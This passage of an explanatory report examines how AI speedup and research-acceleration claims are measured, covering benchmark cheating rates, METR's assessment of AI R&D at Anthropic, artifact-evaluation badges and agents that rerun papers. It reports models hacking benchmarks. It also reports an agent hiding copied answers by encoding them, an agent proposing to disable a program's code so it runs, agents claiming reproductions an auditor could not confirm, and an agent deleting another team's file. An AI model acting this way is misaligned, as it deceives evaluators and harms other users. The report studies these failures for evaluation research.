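Far fewer hacks affected GSO's main score, which requires 95% of the expert's speedup. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that met this threshold, since crude tricks seldom match good engineering. Penalizing them still moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector, itself an AI model, by checking hundreds of its classifications by hand, but they acknowledge that the line between a hack and an optimization can be surprisingly ambiguous.

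A newer model can still outperform older ones after this kind of cleaning. Before scoring its kernel study, METR removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 tasks (Stanford counts 43), along with 17 solutions it couldn't time reliably and one that had probably read the correct answer from leftover memory. On the remaining tasks, o3-mini achieved an average speedup of 1.81x, as much as the best results of three older models combined. The comparison was a little unfair to o1, one of the three, which had 40 attempts per task instead of 300 because it cost more to run.

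### Do newer models cheat more?

The clearest evidence of a trend error comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. It ran models on SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real software, under standard and stricter conditions. The stricter conditions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point but lowered the score of a later model, Opus 4.8 Max, by 14.1 points. The standard test therefore overstated the improvement between the two models by at least 13 points. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points, the most of any model in the study, which suggests the company did not design the test to favor itself. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a separate correction of the same benchmark, by researchers at three Chinese institutions, that lowered one highly ranked model's score by 21.48 points.

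But Cursor found no such escalation in OpenAI's GPT models, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), doesn't support a general trend. AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With that many runs, differences this small could easily be chance. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers blamed training methods instead.

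The most recent figures, from December 2026, also vary more by developer than by date. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and one for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

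| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates can't be used to correct a speedup score, because the scenarios are ordinary jobs rather than speed tests. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The rates are still evidence against the idea that the strongest models always cheat most.

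If cheating is now falling, raw scores understate progress. Suppose an older model passes 50 of 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating, and a newer one passes 55, one of them by cheating. The raw score rises by 5 tasks, but the number passed without cheating rises by 14, from 40 to 54. A forecaster needs both models' cheating rates on that benchmark to tell whether the raw trend overstates or understates progress.

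### Tests that understate what agents can do

A strict test can also underestimate a model's ability, especially if the model gets one attempt and no feedback. In the original KernelBench results, the best kernels from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 averaged only a 1.05x speedup. METR put the same three models into an agent that ran their code, timed it and built on the better attempts. The average rose to 1.81x, and speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. The original test cost less than $1 per task, while METR spent up to $35, which is still cheap compared with a human kernel engineer.

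METR also calculated that anyone planning to run a plain PyTorch model for more than 27 hours on an H100 would save money by having o3-mini optimize it first. That is useful for a small research project, but it doesn't show that the agents could replace experts. They couldn't adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known kernel written by specialists, to new requirements. METR guessed that leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years optimizing each model design.

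Measurement choices can hide a trend. A graph of METR's 1.81x speedup for models from 2024 and the 0.88x that GPT-5.5 averaged in KernelBench-Verified in 2026 would make AI appear to be getting worse at writing kernels, even though GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 had no feedback and a faster baseline to beat, and its slow kernels lowered its average. METR kept the original program whenever the AI's version was slower, so its score for a task could never fall below 1x.

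### How much of a laboratory's research AI does

Speedup benchmarks measure only indirectly whether AI accelerates research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR instead spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

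The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a figure of 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

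The 1.9 figure is a ratio of two growth rates, so an error that added the same number of points every year wouldn't inflate it. If true progress rose from 10 points a year to 16, the ratio would be 1.6. Adding 4 false points a year to both periods would lower it to 1.4 (20 ÷ 14), while adding them only to the later period would raise it to 2 (20 ÷ 10). Cursor's results are a reason to consider the second case, because the gap it found appeared between two Claude models released in 2026. But those results cover only two coding benchmarks, and I know of no evidence of a similar gap across the whole index. METR lists excessive tuning to benchmarks as one way its estimate could be too high.

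METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, 80% of the increase is 0.8, or 40% of current progress. This accounting is rough because people and AI systems work on the same projects. METR had no decisive evidence for its guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. In informal polls, which METR gave little weight, some gave figures as high as 12x. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. As of October 2026, AI systems had not carried out major model-training work independently.

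The uncertainty affects decisions about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

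AI has improved fastest at research tasks that a computer can check, including speedup tasks, because developers can train models on them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can therefore earn its speedup score without cheating and still be much weaker at deciding which experiments are worth running.

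## Artifact evaluation: what reviewers and AI agents catch

In artifact evaluation, conference volunteers check the code and data behind a paper, called artifacts, by trying to run them. Papers that pass receive badges. The process catches missing files, broken programs and numbers that don't match the paper. It is much less likely to catch an unfair comparison, because the standard badges don't require anyone to tune the baseline or question what the timing includes. AI agents can now do parts of this work for about $12 or less per attempt, but researchers have mostly tested them on the same narrow task of reproducing a paper's results.

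### What happens at a systems conference

Evaluation starts after the conference has accepted a paper, and the outcome can't reverse that decision. The *Call for Artifact Evaluations* for MLSys 2026, a machine learning systems conference, gave authors until March 8 to submit their artifacts and scheduled the results for April 16. Taking part was optional.

MLSys recruits early-career researchers, including first-year PhD students, as artifact reviewers. Reviewers follow the authors' instructions and can send them anonymous questions if the code doesn't work. ACM CAIS, another conference that evaluates systems research, assigns each reviewer one or two artifacts and estimates 10 to 20 hours of work per artifact, according to its *Call for AEC Members*.

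Reviewers need suitable hardware to run the code, so MLSys asks authors to state the minimum hardware it requires. USENIX, the association that runs the operating systems conference OSDI, suggests that authors with unusual equipment let reviewers use it remotely. SOSP's *Artifact Evaluation* describes the process as cooperative, unlike ordinary paper review. Authors choose which badges to seek and may fix problems that reviewers find.

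Most of these conferences use ACM's badges.

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The material is in a permanent public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | It is complete, documented and usable |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | It is also organized well enough for others to build on |
| Results Reproduced | A separate team got the main results with the authors' material |
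| Results Replicated | A separate team got them without the authors' material |

Only the last two badges concern the results, as *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) points out. MLSys offers Available, Functional and Reproduced. OSDI offered only Available in 2026, and USENIX's rules for that badge don't require the code to work or to be correct. In its *OSDI '24 Call for Artifacts*, USENIX had still promised to assess whether artifacts were functional and whether key results could be reproduced.

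A rise in submissions may explain the change, though USENIX's 2026 call gives no reason. USENIX's *Message from the OSDI ’26 Program Co-Chairs* (2026) reports 669 submissions, more than twice as many as in any earlier year.

Even where a conference offers the Reproduced badge, many papers don't receive it. The website sysartifacts, where systems conferences post their results, lists one conference with 44 Available badges, 42 Functional and 21 Reproduced. Some authors may not have applied for the Reproduced badge, so the papers without it didn't necessarily fail.

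### The right number from the wrong comparison

A Results Reproduced badge is good evidence that the authors' script gives roughly the published result, but it doesn't show that the script makes a fair comparison. The *Evaluator guide* from secartifacts, written for reviewers at security conferences, says they need not judge a paper's scientific soundness, because the program committee has already accepted it. The guide asks reviewers who happen to notice a technical flaw to contact the chairs.

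The program committee and the artifact committee can both miss a fault that is visible only in the code, such as a setting that restricts the baseline to one processor core. The program committee judges the comparison mainly from the paper's text, and the artifact committee, which opens the code, has no duty to judge the comparison.

In the TurboQuant dispute, a reviewer who timed the released code would probably have noticed that TurboQuant ran far slower than published. Correcting that error would still have left a false speedup of at least 17,000x over RaBitQ, because the same script would have run RaBitQ in slow Python on a single core.

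Yang and Wang's test of a topology optimization speedup follows the same pattern. The speedup fell by a factor of 39 in total, but rerunning the original two programs on one workstation accounted for only a factor of 1.7. The rest came from replacing the classical code and comparing designs of equal quality.

### How well badges have held up

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers that reported experiments with language models, all from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and appeared to come with complete code and data, but the researchers could run only five of these. They partly reproduced the published results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

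The largest discrepancy was in a study of how well GPT-4 translates programs between programming languages. The study reported that 79.9% of the translations from Python worked, but in 15 repeats the average never rose above 56%. The paper didn't state which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and the drop may partly reflect a different model.

Angermeir and colleagues also checked whether the badges were still accurate a year after the conferences awarded them. About half of the papers with a Reusable badge no longer met its requirements. (Their paper gives the total as 16, but its counts add up to 15.) Of those that failed, four had incomplete artifacts, three had artifacts that didn't work, and one lacked adequate instructions. This test was harsher than the original review because the researchers deliberately didn't ask the authors for help. Some failures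 also came from models that OpenAI had since withdrawn, which no reviewer could have prevented.

In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers and also found that badges often showed that an artifact existed but didn't guarantee that it would run.

Working code can also produce results that differ from the paper's. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) examined 23 software engineering papers with Reusable badges and found 20 tables, in 13 of the papers, that didn't match the artifacts. Some mismatches were rounding errors, but one paper reported a value of 100 where the artifact gave 68. Baek and Pradel reported the 16 more serious mismatches to the papers' authors, who confirmed 14. A Reusable badge doesn't certify results, so the review for it wouldn't be expected to catch these errors.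 None of the 2024 papers at the four conferences in the study had a badge for reproduced results.

Reviewers may also disagree about what a badge requires. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two people independently assess 24 artifacts using draft criteria. The two assessors chose the same final badge for only 54% of the artifacts. They disagreed on basic questions, such as whether the Functional badge requires a full reproduction or only a representative run. With clearer criteria, agreement on a later set of 60 artifacts reached a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

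### Evidence that review helps

The best evidence on the effect of artifact evaluation comes from security conferences, where researchers have compared reviewed and unreviewed artifacts. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 744 machine learning papers published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. They spent up to an hour getting each artifact to run and up to ten hours training its model. About 60% of the papers released no code, and 56% of the available artifacts didn't run at all.

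One study found that introducing artifact evaluation in 2020 did not significantly change how many papers released code, but that artifacts that had passed review worked more often than the others. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites this study as finding no improvement in functionality either, which contradicts the study's abstract.

The higher success rate doesn't prove that review improved the code, because authors volunteer for evaluation and those with tidy, working programs have the most reason to do so. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation easier to assess. It compared ACSAC and WiSec, which had both introduced evaluation in 2017, with two conferences that had none. At ACSAC, more than 90% of the available artifacts went through evaluation, and those that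 did were more likely to run. WiSec's artifacts did about as well as those from the conferences without evaluation.

ACSAC's result is encouraging because few artifacts there skipped review, so self-selection is less likely to explain it. But the benefit was modest, since about 40% of ACSAC's artifacts ran, compared with 35% across all four conferences. Of the 2,009 papers in the study, only 3.9% had an artifact that came within 10% of the published results, even though the researchers counted a paper as reproduced if they could confirm only part of it.

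Code can earn a Results Reproduced badge, the strictest common check, and still be hard to reuse. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried 97 artifacts with that badge and got 43 (44%) working. Of the rest, about 12 were missing or incomplete, 23 needed resources that are hard to obtain, and 19 failed to run within an hour. An artifact that needs rare hardware may still have deserved its badge, so the success rate measures ease of reuse more than the quality of the original review.

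Together, these studies suggest that artifact evaluation makes working code somewhat more likely, and that its effect varies between conferences. They don't measure how often the process exposes a weak baseline.

### MLPerf: rules before results

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, which also runs AlgoPerf. Its rules set the terms of a comparison before anyone runs it. Most entrants are companies that sell chips, servers or cloud computing. In the main training benchmark, they train a specified model on specified data until it reaches a set quality, and the score is the time this takes. The rules define when timing starts and stops. Entrants repeat each task several times, discard the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest.

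MLPerf's inference benchmark also requires answers to reach a set share of a reference model's accuracy, often 99% or 99.9%. Some tests limit latency too, so a company can't raise its throughput by making users wait.

MLPerf entrants submit their code and logs, which competitors can inspect before MLCommons publishes the results. These reviewers are specialists with a commercial reason to find a rival's mistakes, whereas a conference volunteer may be new to the field. MLPerf also largely avoids the weak-baseline problem, because each company tunes its own system rather than a competitor's. In the training benchmark, companies may also adopt better settings from a rival's entry during the review period.

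The rules still permit extensive tuning to the benchmark. A company can spend months writing kernels for the exact matrix sizes in the specified model, and it can use fewer bits per number as long as the result meets the quality target. The rules forbid code that recognizes the test inputs or reuses stored answers. Even so, a permitted optimization for one model may do little for a customer who runs another.

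MLPerf scores have other limits. The training clock leaves out some preparation, including compile time up to a limit. Companies choose which tasks to enter, so they can skip those that would make their products look slow. The score is a time or a rate and doesn't include price. A system with more chips can win without being more efficient. MLPerf also covers few tasks, and it often has no test that isolates a new technique, such as a way to compress a cache or share a model among customers. AlgoPerf fills part of that gap for training algorithms by holding the hardware fixed.

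### AI agents that rerun papers

Agents could relieve the shortage of reviewers. Baek and Pradel built Artisan, which writes a script to regenerate a table of results from a paper's artifact. Wu and colleagues built ArtifactCopilot, which examines an artifact and recommends badges. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, used an agent to install and run the code from security papers. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents the hardest of these tasks, reproducing the central result of each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers.

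| Study | What counted as success | Success rate | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and Pradel | A script that regenerates the table without copying it | 44 of 60 tables | $0.45 |
| Wu and colleagues | The same badge that human judges chose | 71% of 60 artifacts | $0.125 |
| Heye and colleagues | Running code that people had managed to run | 28% | not reported |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The paper's result, within a set tolerance | 15% to 41% for the best agent, depending on what the authors released | $12.21 |

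The percentages can't be used to rank the systems because their tasks differ too much. The costs aren't directly comparable either, because Salunkhe and colleagues include GPU time, which made up 78% of their total, while the figures for Artisan and ArtifactCopilot cover only AI model fees.

#### Artisan and the temptation to copy

An agent that has to produce a known number can copy it. In Baek and Pradel's early tests, one agent hid the copying by encoding the expected table as a string of characters that its script then decoded. Artisan therefore replaces the digits in the table with question marks before the agent sees it. When the agent submits a script, the system runs it in a fresh environment and reveals which of its numbers are correct, but not the right values for the others. A second AI model then reads the script to check that it computes the results rather than copying them.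 The number of scripts that copied their results fell from 21 of 60 without this check to 2 with it.

Artisan's success rate would probably be lower on machine learning systems papers. Baek and Pradel excluded 19 papers for needing GPUs or other special hardware, and they chose only tables that a person had already reproduced. Artisan also requires an exact match, so in its current form it can't check a speedup table, because almost any measured running time varies from run to run.

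In 20 of its 44 successes, Artisan skipped slow parts of the experiment, for example by processing raw data that the authors had saved. This is reasonable when a full run takes hundreds of hours, and it can expose transcription or analysis errors. But checking a speed claim this way would mean dividing one saved timing by another without running either program.

#### Agents as badge reviewers

When ArtifactCopilot rated an artifact at least Functional, human judges nearly always agreed, but it rated only about half of the artifacts they considered Reusable that highly. In a typical mistake, it followed one documented set of instructions, hit a technical failure and lowered the score without trying another way. It gave 32 of the 60 artifacts the same badge in all three runs. The human judges used the same detailed criteria as the agent, so the 71% agreement doesn't show how often it would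 match a real conference committee.

An evaluator using those criteria checks whether the code's output supports at least one claim or result in the paper. None of the criteria covers the baseline, so an agent could apply them perfectly and still approve a comparison with baseline code that was twenty times too slow.

Heye and colleagues tested an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, so its 28% success rate is weak evidence about current agents. In one case, the agent proposed disabling every line of a program so that the program would finish without errors. About two-thirds of the artifacts that it reported as running were ones that Olszewski and colleagues had marked as not running. The agent may have repaired some of these, but a conference couldn't accept its reports without checking them.

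Heye and colleagues also came closest to checking fairness, with a separate tool that searches a paper for known weaknesses in its method, including missing or inadequate baselines. It detected seven kinds of weakness with at least 90% accuracy, but the test collection had only 30 papers, and the researchers needed some of those for calibration. The tool reads only the text, so it couldn't have detected that RaBitQ ran on one core.

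#### RECLAIM

For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues set the result to reproduce, the tolerance and a GPU time budget in advance. They chose the experiment that needed the least GPU time while still supporting the paper's central claim. The agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released, then had to install the software, run the experiment and report the results. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the logs and outputs so that an agent couldn't pass just by claiming success. Its verdicts largely agreed with those of human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1.

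DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on papers with released code, data and model weights, reproducing 41% of them. It also did best when the agent had to train the model, reproducing 27%. When the agent had to write the code, Muse Spark 1.2 did best, reproducing 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues chose similar numbers of papers from each group, although papers without code are less common at the conference. If each group counted in proportion to their estimate of its share of conference papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall rate would be about 30%. That is probably too high for the whole conference, because they favored papers with cheap experiments.

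Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU time on average, so a larger GPU budget wouldn't have helped much. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the paper's method from scratch and never check any part of it against the published numbers. In 46 runs, the agent ran the wrong experiment. The agents' assessments of their own work were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs.

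Another 76 runs followed the paper's method but missed its result. An auditor would most want to understand these cases, because the error could be in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether it is, since they had no human reproductions for comparison and ran each agent only once per paper. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the results don't show what the strongest agents of 2026 can do. They note that recent models have nearly solved an earlier benchmark, CORE-Bench, which contains only papers whose released code is known to work.

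#### Do agents test fairness?

The agents in these studies mostly repeated the authors' work. In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' main program. An agent gets full marks for reproducing an unfair comparison and would get no credit for tuning the baseline and finding a smaller speedup.

A better test for this purpose would be to give an agent the artifact and ask it to make the baseline as fast as possible without changing its output. None of the four studies tried this. Agents already have much of the necessary skill, as their results on kernel and code-speed benchmarks show. But they also cheat on those benchmarks, so an agent might speed up a baseline by breaking it. The task would need hidden tests and a person to read the fastest code.

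### Costs and objections

Reviewer time is the most immediate limit. Wu and colleagues report that EuroSys, another systems conference, needed 98 committee members in 2025. OSDI accepted at least 134 of its 669 submissions in 2026. In 2023, 58% of its accepted papers took part in evaluation. If the same share had sought a full evaluation in 2026, and two people had each spent 10 to 20 hours per paper, the work would have taken about 1,600 to 3,100 hours. The committee had a little over three weeks.

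Fairness checks would add to this. Tuning a baseline properly can take more compute than the original experiment. One of the optimizer comparisons described earlier used about 30,000 GPU-hours, which is more than any volunteer can run for one paper. A committee could more realistically ask authors to report how they tuned each method, then test one or two suspicious settings.

Some researchers don't think artifact evaluation should verify results. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* reports that panelists at a 2023 workshop on operating systems agreed that evaluation should concentrate on making artifacts available and reusable. There is a good argument for this view, because most of the audits in the earlier sections succeeded when someone could get the code and change it, often years after publication. An Available badge makes a later check possible,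 even though it doesn't verify a speedup. The argument is weaker for claims that engineers or investors act on within days.

ACM CAIS lets companies that cannot release their code earn the Functional and Reproduced badges by showing private artifacts to reviewers in confidence. This is better than no check, but outsiders cannot later use the code to compare the system with a stronger baseline. Readers must therefore trust that the committee looked for problems its instructions may not have mentioned.

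Other experiments are too large to repeat. No committee will retrain a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens to confirm that an optimizer helped. Reviewers can check the logs or run a smaller version, as Salunkhe and colleagues did when they chose the supporting experiment that needed the fewest resources. But a small run can succeed even if the claim would fail at full scale, since some optimizer gains shrink as models grow.

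Even when an experiment is inexpensive, a reviewer who runs it only once could confirm a lucky result or reject a sound one. Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws in code. Over 30 runs with the same settings, its precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82%. The original researchers had run the experiment twice.

### Which check exposes which fault

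The table compares ACM's badges with MLPerf's rules. A careful artifact reviewer may do more than the badges require, especially if the authors' script makes it easy to change a setting.

| Fault | Check that exposes it | Required for an ACM badge? | Required by MLPerf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods ran on different hardware | Run both on the same machine | No, reviewers can repeat the authors' setup | No, it compares whole systems, but entrants disclose their hardware |
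| The baseline was slow | Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method | No | No, but each entrant has a strong reason to tune its own system |
| The results differ in quality | Time both methods to the same quality | No | Yes |
| The method exploits the test data | Use hidden or altered inputs | No | Partly, through a ban on code that recognizes the test inputs |
| The clock missed some of the work | State the timing boundary and time the whole job | No, though reviewers can often see the boundary in the code | The boundary is fixed and public, but leaves out some preparation |
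| The result came from a lucky run | Repeat the experiment and report the spread | No set number of runs, but Results Reproduced needs at least one new result | Repeated runs for training |
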